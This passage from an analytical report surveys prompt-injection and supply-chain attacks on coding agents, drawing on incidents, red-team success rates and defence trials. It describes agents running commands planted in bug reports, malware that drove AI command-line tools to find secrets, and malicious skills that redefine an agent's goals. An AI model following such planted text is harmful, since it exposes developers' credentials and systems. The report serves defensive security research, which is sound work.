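Cline and Khan agree that the handler was vulnerable and that an outsider obtained the token. Neither has published a malicious issue or a log showing that the handler acted on one. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release process between January 31 and February 3, with traces typical of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released publicly. Khan calls the handler the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. When Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project,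 Claude ran the planted command every time. Injection is therefore the likely explanation, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

Most of the steps after the injection would have been ordinary hacking, and Cline could have stopped the attack at several of them. It has since stopped using caches in any process that handles publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular release process. It also says that any future handler will have read-only access and no shell.

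### Malware that used the agent

The compromise of Nx, a tool for building software projects, did far more confirmed damage than either of those attacks, but the attackers didn't need to deceive an agent with planted text. They published malicious versions of several Nx packages on August 26, 2025. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) put Nx's npm downloads at 4.6 million a week.

In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the incident, Strumpflohner explains that the attackers stole a publishing token through an injection flaw in the project's automated workflows. The attack used conventional injection, like SQL injection, and did not involve a language model. However, Snyk, a security company, reports an estimate that Claude Code generated the code change that introduced the flaw. If so, the model wrote insecure code without anyone attacking it.

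The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the developer's computer and tried to use them to find sensitive files. It then uploaded what it collected to public GitHub repositories. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* says the attack led to the theft of thousands of developer credentials, and compares the use of AI tools to the established technique of exploiting trusted software already on the machine.

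It is unclear how much the agents contributed to the theft. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* notes that an ordinary search command could have found the same files, so the AI step looked almost like a test. The malicious versions stayed online for about four hours according to Safety and Nx, or just over five according to Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity. During that time, victims' credentials would have been at risk even if the victims had no AI tools installed.

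An attacker had tried something similar a month earlier with Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. AWS (2025), the company's cloud division, says the attacker used an overly permissive access token to add malicious code to the public source code of the Q extension for VS Code. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to users.

The added code tried to call the Q command-line agent when the extension started, but a syntax error made the call fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, therefore describes the code as inert and gives it a medium severity score. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. It has confirmed both the tampering and the failure, so there is little doubt about attribution. The attacker tried to misuse the agent by altering the product that called it, rather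 than by misleading the agent through something it read.

Both attacks could count as prompt injection under a loose definition, because each was meant to put an attacker's instructions into a model's context. But the attacker's program was already running on the victim's computer when it called the agent.

### Add-ons and deceived users

*The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026) describes the latest reported add-on case, from late October 2026, in which a fake Claude Code extension appeared briefly in Cursor's marketplace and installed a backdoor for remote logins on developers' computers. The extension's own code could do this without a model's help. Trent's article comments on other people's findings, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from Cursor or the discoverer.

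In some attacks, the attacker deceives the user before the agent does anything. On April 23, 2026, the security company Field Effect found a program for stealing data from Macs that had arrived through a Cursor session running Claude Code. SecuriTricks' *AMOS Stealer delivered via Cursor AI agent session* (2026) explains that the attackers tricked the user into asking the agent to download and run the program. It collected passwords, login keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them out within two minutes. The agent followed its user's request, so this was closer to an ordinary scam than to indirect injection.

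Attackers have also tried to exploit package names that AI models invent. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware analysed several malicious npm packages from what it calls an AI slopsquatting campaign. One posed as a payment kit for mobile apps and downloaded malware as soon as a program loaded it. The attack on the package registry was real, but the packages' presence there doesn't establish that a model recommended one to a victim.

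A finding from September 2026 parallels the experiments on package installation, but it involved real companies and no known attacker. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses research on agents that installed unvetted code named in software vendors' own instruction files. In one case, a file from the vendor Clerk referred to a package name that was missing from the registry. An attacker who registered such a name could have exploited the vendor's instructions without changing them.

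### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

A malicious skill can deceive the agent, attack the computer directly, or do both. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries that list skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials and watched what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that triggered a warning and confirmed 157 as deliberately malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157.

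One actor, who used templates to imitate known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills. Most of the skills were closer to conventional malware than to prompt injection. In 110, the researchers found steps to download and run outside code but no attempt to override the agent's instructions or safety rules. Another 16 attempted an override without such a download, and eight did both. Even so, 84.2% of the individual problems were in the skills' written instructions, where a scanner that reads only program code would miss them.

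The count of 157 is a lower bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their test had missed. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would include about 80 more attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that did not activate during the 60-second test, and some of those could have been harmful. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

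Other surveys used different registries and methods. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries, including some that already screened their skills for malware. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three marketplaces but checked only a sample of the flagged skills by hand. A much higher figure comes from ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills, where attackers planted many malicious skills in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's March 2026 estimate of the campaign's size.

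| Source | Skills covered | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | 157 confirmed | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 confirmed | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 in three marketplaces | 82 that concealed their purpose | 0.06% |
| Cisco's ClawHavoc estimate | All of ClawHub | Over 800 | About 20% |

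The ClawHub figure is more than a hundred times the share in the January audit, mainly because a campaign of bulk uploads can quickly fill a small registry. Counts for ClawHub also depend on how researchers treat copies. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills there by hand, counting copies republished under other names as separate skills. The team did not have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

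*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. In 607 of them (86.3%), a harmless-looking task required the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. The paper concludes that most of these skills were familiar software supply-chain attacks in a new format. A few were closer to injection, including two that used the skill's description to redefine the agent's identity and goals.

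These shares don't measure a user's chance of infection, because people don't choose skills at random. They look for familiar names, which attackers imitate, and may install one skill thousands of times and another never. A bulk upload of malicious skills also raises the share even if nobody downloads them. If someone did install ten skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 1.6% at a share of 0.16% and 89% at a share of 20%.

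After a user installs a malicious skill, the agent still has to load it and carry out the harmful part, which agents seldom did in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Estimating infection risk would require data on how many people installed each malicious skill and what their agents then did. The estimate would also have to include skills from outside the registries. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports that the company Island found thousands of malicious GitHub repositories posing as skills and MCP servers.

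### Self-replicating prompts and ordinary worms

Nobody has publicly confirmed a self-replicating prompt spreading outside a test. Wu and colleagues list several earlier self-spreading attacks on agents, including Morris II and AgentWorm, all of which come from research.

The worms that have spread among software developers are ordinary code. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a series of attacks on npm called Shai-Hulud, in which malware searches for credentials that help it infect more packages. Two more waves followed in May 2026, and on June 1 another attack compromised at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. These worms don't need a model to follow or copy an instruction, which may be one reason attackers have not needed self-replicating prompts.

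A user's account from August 2026 describes an attack that persisted without replicating itself. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack*, the user rebuilt an infected computer, but a malicious skill file survived, with instructions to download the malware again whenever the agent loaded the file. The method is plausible, and restoring a backup of an agent's skills could well bring such a file back. But neither Anthropic nor a public forensic report had confirmed the account when the article appeared.

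The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A self-replicating prompt could look like an ordinary note or message. To trace it, investigators would need records of what each of several agents had read and written.

### Why the record is incomplete

Many victims would have no reason to suspect an injection. Forever's customer had monitoring that stopped the installation, but on most computers a successful attack might leave only a normal-looking command from the user's own account. In the Cline case, signs of tampering were visible in the project's public records from January 31, and Khan, an outsider, drew attention to them. Even when investigators find the malicious command, they may be unable to recover the text that led to it.

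Companies can also play down an incident at first. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) originally described an attempted code change that had not affected users. AWS later revised it to acknowledge that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. BeyondMachines reports that the case became widely known because the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". An attacker who wanted to steal data would have had no reason to contact the press.

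Security companies discover many of these attacks, and they often sell protection against them. That doesn't make their reports false, and the affected organisations confirmed the main facts for Nx, Cline and Amazon Q. The Downloads case has no such confirmation because the customer is anonymous. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) and other journalists' articles about the case rely on Forever's account of what happened on the customer's machine.

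There is no complete register of these attacks. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms, so it leaves out attacks that nobody reported. Its entry on Cline brings together Cline's statement, Khan's article and reports from security companies. The CVE catalogue has an entry for the altered Amazon Q extension but wouldn't normally have one for an attack on a customer whose agent followed instructions in a planted file.

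Casework from the security company Sophos is more systematic but covers only its customers. Sophos reviewed a year of cases up to June 29, 2026, and found 86 that its staff had tagged as involving AI. After checking each one, it confirmed only 34 as hostile AI activity. That category is much broader than prompt injection and includes attackers who use AI to write malware. Attack names can also confuse readers. ReversingLabs named one malware family PromptMink because its makers relied heavily on AI to write the malicious packages and the lures, not because it injected prompts.

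The most recent months are especially hard to judge because investigations take time. At Cline, more than a week passed between the first signs of tampering and Khan's disclosure, and another eight days passed before anyone published the altered program. Trent's article appeared on December 8, 2026, but both its incidents date from late October, and there appears to be no well-documented public case of injection from November or early December.

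## Success rates measured by developers and by outside testers

Incident reports can't show how often an attack on a current product would work, because failed attempts rarely leave a trace. Developers and the testers they hire therefore attack the models themselves and count the successes. Anthropic publishes many of these counts in system cards, the long reports it releases with its models. The attack success rates it reported in 2026 for one model, Claude Opus 5, ranged from 0% to 91%. These figures are compatible because each applies to a particular set of attacks, number of attempts, set of safeguards and type of task.

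### What a success rate depends on

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every model. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* is a small fixed test for coding agents, with 35 samples that contain a planted instruction and ten harmless samples to check for false alarms. Fixed tests make models easy to compare, but a model may resist every attack on the list and still be vulnerable to a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 warns that fixed lists can give "a false sense of security". An adaptive test is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

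Extra attempts help the attacker even if the attacks stay the same. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes an older benchmark on which a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of three Claude models. Given 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8, a twofold difference that was not visible in the single-attempt results. It is hard to say which figure is closer to real conditions, because an agent may read a malicious bug report only once, but an attacker can file the same report with hundreds of projects.

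The type of task can matter more than the model. Without added safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding tests and 29.7% in web browser tests, though the two kinds of test also used different attacks. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one constrained coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model worked through a computer's graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th.

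Safeguards lowered that last figure to 57.1%. In Anthropic's browser tests, they lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 3.7% to 0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the 0% rate holds only in auto mode, which screens both incoming text and outgoing actions.

### Coding results in Anthropic's system cards

For coding, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. The cards give the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

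Anthropic calls this attacker adaptive, but it has adapted to older models, not the one under test. Earlier system cards also reported a bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the model's system card came out.

The table gives results from three cards, all for models that reason in text before they act.

| Card | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with injection safeguards | Scenarios, with injection safeguards |
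|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

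The card for Fable 5 compares an attack success rate of 0.41% with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic measured the 0.41% on Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for requests related to hacking or biology and can hand them to another model. Anthropic left these out to measure the model itself, and described them as an additional layer of protection. It measured both rates with safeguards against injection turned on. Without those safeguards, the rates were 0.45% for Mythos 5 and 7.03% for Opus 4.8.

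In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported an attack success rate of 9.70% for Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on, more than 20 times the rate for Mythos 5. The classifiers, which are meant to stop users from misusing the model, had sent nearly all the requests to Opus 4.8, which was easier to inject than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 produced 99% of the valid responses.

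The same effect probably explains most of the rise for Opus 5 between July and September, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in the September test. The classifiers would presumably trigger less often in ordinary coding, because most bug fixes look nothing like hacking.

Fable 5.1's rate of 9.26% also mostly measures Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests are not a random sample. The classifiers may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones.

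The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan found that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had let the models reason first. The July card's figure for Opus 5 in that setting was 0.41%. The corrected figure is 3.61%, although the later test also included the switch to Opus 4.8.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Gray Swan then trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The September card reports the new version's results on the same 40 scenarios.

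| Model | Old attacker | New attacker | New attacker, with injection safeguards | Scenarios with a success, new attacker and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Changing only the attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked much safer than either Fable model, but without safeguards it did worst against the new attacker. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do against a better attacker.

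Fable 5.1 again did well on the requests it answered itself, with no successful attacks in 2,826 requests. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, so attacks on it must have succeeded almost 90% of the time to produce the overall rate of 56.87%. Unlike Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 also failed on requests they handled themselves.

The safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 by four fifths but didn't fully protect any scenario. At 18.21% per attempt, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success within four tries, if the attempts were independent and every scenario were equally vulnerable. The safeguards are less effective against repeated attempts than against a single one.

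Anthropic describes the new test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers don't know the target's set-up in advance and risk detection with each attempt. The first point is reasonable, since Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test and its success rate on unfamiliar ones would probably be lower. The second point is weaker, because anyone can buy Claude Code and practise on their own computer, where the eventual victim can't see the failed attempts.

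Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, so future rates won't be comparable with those from the old one. The September figures also describe a model that is no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of that version's system card.

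### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google published no separate attack success rate for coding in the cards that VentureBeat compared in February 2026. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave scores on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't divide them by type of task or show how they changed with repeated attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google claimed greater resistance than earlier models but gave no absolute rates by type of task. Both companies have since released newer models, so the comparison may not hold for their latest cards.

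When a developer publishes no figure, buyers have to rely on outside tests, though the missing figure doesn't mean the product is less secure. The AIShellJack experiments, which found success rates of 41% to 84%, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only inside other companies' editors. Their attacks and settings also differ too much from Shade's for a direct comparison. Anthropic's cards include results for newer GPT and Gemini models, but on a general injection benchmark rather than the Shade coding test.

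### A general benchmark and the effect of repeated attempts

Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The benchmark contains fixed attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Its tasks cover coding, other tool use and graphical interfaces. The version in the July card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

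| Model | Success rate, one attempt | Success rate, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

The reported success rate within 15 attempts is 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the difference between this figure and the one implied by the single-attempt rate. A reported single-attempt rate of 0.2% could stand for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give between 2.2% and 3.7% within 15 attempts. The bottom of that range is still slightly above 2.0%, but with so few successes, chance could account for the remaining difference.

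Another possible explanation is that some scenarios are weaker than others. Suppose all the successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 28 scenarios. An overall rate of 0.2% would then mean a rate of 5.6% in that scenario and zero in the rest. At least one of 15 attempts would succeed in that scenario 58% of the time, which averages out to 2.1% over all 28. The real pattern may be less extreme, but any concentration of successes would put the 15-attempt figure below 3.0%.

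GPT-5.6 Sol's results support this explanation, and its rates are high enough that rounding matters little. If each attempt independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the reported figure is 20.0%. Most users may therefore face less risk than the average rate suggests, while someone whose work resembles a weak scenario faces much more.

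The September card uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model had not changed. The new attacks are one likely reason, and the test now also allowed the switch to Opus 4.8. The rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

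Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants attacked in the competitions, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to those models. Both choices make the comparison fairer to Anthropic's competitors.

Fixed attacks were much easier to resist in the benchmark's coding scenarios. They succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 56.87% of single attempts. Opus 4.8 answered a large share of the requests in both tests, so its involvement can't explain the difference.

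### No successes in 720 runs

Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's current products for the company, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attack attempts (72 scenarios, ten runs each) succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic, so the company could not have trained its models on them.

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the highest true rate at which a run of failures this long would still happen 5% of the time. If all 720 runs were independent, the bound p would satisfy

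(1 − p)^720 = 0.05

which gives about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same task and the same planted text, so a model that resists the text once will probably resist it again. If the ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 72 observations, and the bound would rise to about 4%. The appropriate figure lies somewhere between the two. The uneven results on the IPI benchmark are a reason not to rely on the lower one.

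Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had tuned on an older model, Opus 4.7. The agents ran inside Claude Code and Codex, but their tasks involved tools that returned text or a browser that they operated through screenshots, rather than ordinary programming. The zero is therefore closer to a general benchmark result than to a success rate for attacks on agents that are writing code.

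The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 runs if that average covers the same three models. The equivalent safeguard in Codex, an automatic reviewer, reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate could be different.

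Willison responded the day after Anthropic's announcement. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users.

### Three or four successes in five

Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on August 26, 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three of five runs. Rehberger also reported a variant that succeeded in three of five runs under one configuration and four of five under another.

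The 60% and 80% rates are very uncertain because each comes from only five runs. The exact 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 95% for three successes in five, and roughly 28% to 99% for four in five. Rehberger also cautioned that the samples were small and did not give a general attack success rate.

However, small samples can't explain the conflict with the commissioned test, because even 15% is far above that test's upper bounds of 0.4% and 4%. The two results must therefore measure different things.

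Trajectory Labs used an older model to develop a collection of attacks, then measured how often they worked against other products. Rehberger looked for an attack that worked on one product, then measured how reliably it worked. The first approach estimates an average success rate over many attacks. The second shows that at least one effective attack exists, but even a reliable attack found this way doesn't show that most attackers could compromise the product.

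The attack may also fall outside the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated it as a prompt injection, but agreed in an August 30 update that it was not a classic one, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A test of indirect prompt injection could therefore be accurate and still miss this attack, even though the attacker's code still runs on the developer's computer.

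Adding one effective attack would barely have changed the overall success rate in the commissioned test. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in eight of ten runs, the rate would have been 8 in 730, or 1.1%. A real attacker who knew about that attack would have no reason to try the other 72.

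## Trials of defences

An injection does harm only if the model follows the planted text, the text changes what the agent does next, and the resulting action reaches something valuable. A recursive attack also needs the agent to save new text or pass it on. Defenders can try to stop an attack at any of these steps, but a defence that works at one often does nothing at the others.

### Making the model less likely to obey

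Developers can train a model to rank instructions by role, from the system message down to a tool's output. The ranking adds no delay to a session and applies to everything the agent reads. Outsiders can't easily measure its effect, because companies don't release the same model with and without the training. The low success rates of fixed attacks in Anthropic's system cards suggest that such training helps.

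Willison's *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026), a collection of blog posts, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. The agent also had written rules against obeying emails, so the model's training may not fully explain the result. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

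Ranking works only if the model correctly identifies who is speaking. In the experiments on role confusion, the researchers reworded planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, changing its style but not its meaning. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The ranking can also help an attacker whose text is in a trusted position, such as a rule file or a stored note that the agent program loads under the user's role. Zha and Wang suggest that training on this ranking is one reason their worm worked better from the user's prompt than from the system prompt. Ranking therefore protects better against a malicious bug report than against a poisoned rule file.

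A filter is a separate classifier that checks text before the agent acts on it. It can protect only the channels it checks, so a filter on the user's requests will miss an instruction in a test's error message. The detectors in the PackHallu experiments did check the rule files, but even the best one missed a fifth of the malicious files.

### Security skills

Companies that use a model through a provider's interface can't retrain it, but they can write its system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested security skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to recognise and refuse harmful requests. The whole document is in the agent's prompt from the start of each session. An ordinary skill loads only when it seems relevant, so an attacker could use the first message to persuade the model not to load it.

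One trial used RedCode, a public collection of requests for coding agents to run harmful commands or write malware. A language model turned half of the collection into rules of up to 10,000 characters, about 2,400 tokens. The trial tested these rules on the other half with six models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared the rules with existing defences such as Llama Guard 3, a filter that runs as a separate model.

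| Defence | Harmful commands carried out | Malware severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 1.40 |
| One skill for all types of attack | 43.6% | 0.58 |
| A skill for a group of related attacks | 36.2% | Not tested |
| A skill for the exact type of attack | 14.5% | 0.42 |

The single broad skill matched the filter on commands and beat it on malware without a second model. The last row has limited practical use because a maintainer can't know in advance which type of attack a bug report will contain. Some of the broader skills' weakness came from how the researchers condensed the rules. When they pasted the narrow skills together and cut the result to the same length, the rate for groups of related attacks fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

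These results provide little direct evidence about prompt injection. RedCode's harmful requests come from the user, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in files. An agent that refuses a user's plainly harmful request might still carry out the same action if it appears in a project file as a routine step.

The skills rarely made agents refuse legitimate work. Given descriptions of 731 ordinary programming tasks, the models refused an average of 0.14% on safety grounds. Skills written from records of an agent's past failures, instead of from the attacks themselves, were more likely to cause such refusals, and one led Qwen3-Coder-Next to refuse 16.3% of the tasks.

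The main drawback of such skills may be failed tasks rather than refusals, however. With one broad skill written from past failures, GPT-OSS-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests but failed to complete another 92.5%. Without a skill, it had carried out about two thirds. The paper doesn't explain why the model failed so often. If the skill made the model worse at finishing tasks in general, it could also hinder legitimate work, but the researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

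Rewording the requests as role-play weakened protection against harmful commands. One broad skill then let through 47.8% of the requests, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard. Another filter, Prompt Guard 2, refused 99.6% of the role-play requests but had almost no effect on the plain versions. It seems to have detected the role-play template rather than the harm.

The researchers wrote those rewordings without reference to the skills, so an attacker who knew the rules might do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested this kind of adaptive attack on published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The attacks defeated most of the defences. SkillShield and EVOMAL's counter-prompt may therefore be weaker than their results suggest.

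Willison has long objected to defences that only reduce the chance of a successful attack. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If an attacker files the same bug report with 100 projects and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. But the low success rate still protects most of those projects. Training and prompts can also influence what an agent writes in a file it is allowed to edit, while a sandbox can't check that content.

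### CaMeL

Another approach lets a model read untrusted text but prevents that text from choosing the agent's actions. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into labelled slots that the privileged model can refer to without reading their contents.

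Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on that design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program gets the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email.
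3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address. It can't call a tool or add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and therefore from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule written in ordinary code. If the address belongs to a known contact, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

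If the email also contains an order to forward the user's invoices, the order has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding invoices. The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return a different address. Willison's original design had no protection against this, so CaMeL also records where each value came from and restricts where it may go.

The rule doesn't ensure that the value is correct, so an attacker could still get the reminder sent to the wrong person if that person was also a known contact. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or send data somewhere the rules forbid.

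McHugh and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with these guarantees on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and booking travel, while a system without the defence solved 84%. Information can still leak indirectly through some side channels, such as the number of times a program repeats a step.

CaMeL also needs someone to write its security policies and keep them up to date. Its designers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who see too many approval requests will start to accept them all. Willison finds such policies hard to get right even after two decades of work on application security, but he still considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on adding more AI.

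### Why coding is a hard case

CaMeL works best when the user's request contains enough information to make a plan. Given only "Fix the login bug", the privileged model can't know which file is at fault, whether the tests cover it, or what else depends on it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that real software tasks rarely let an agent go straight from the request to a correct implementation. *DeepCode* (2025) adds that programmers often discover important constraints only while coding, so an agent bound to an early plan may resort to poor workarounds or fail.

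One answer is to write a longer plan with a branch for everything the agent might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tried this for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, a task that is similarly open-ended to working on a code project. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

The privileged model could write a more general plan: read the report, find the relevant file, edit it, and run the tests. This would stop the bug report from adding a step that uploads the maintainer's keys. But a model that has read the stranger's report and the project's files must still write the edit. The plan sets the order in which the tools run, but it doesn't control what the edited code does when the next step runs it.

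The approach suits some parts of the job better. Willison describes a pattern in which a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no when asked if it is relevant. Planted text could make that model choose the wrong file, but couldn't pass on a command. But something still has to read the chosen file in full before editing it.

Existing coding agents often use a weaker separation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planning agent that explores the project with tools that can't change it, then writes a plan for the user to review. Planted text can influence the plan, but the user sees the plan before any edits begin. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions, which suggests that people do read the plans. Many of the plan rejections probably concern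 software design, so they don't show how often a user would notice a malicious step.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

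An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

The bug-fixing agent reads untrusted reports from strangers, runs with the maintainer's credentials, and can edit the project. The maintainer could give it only reports from known contributors, run it in a disposable environment with no credentials, or have a person review every change before it takes effect. Each option makes the agent less useful.

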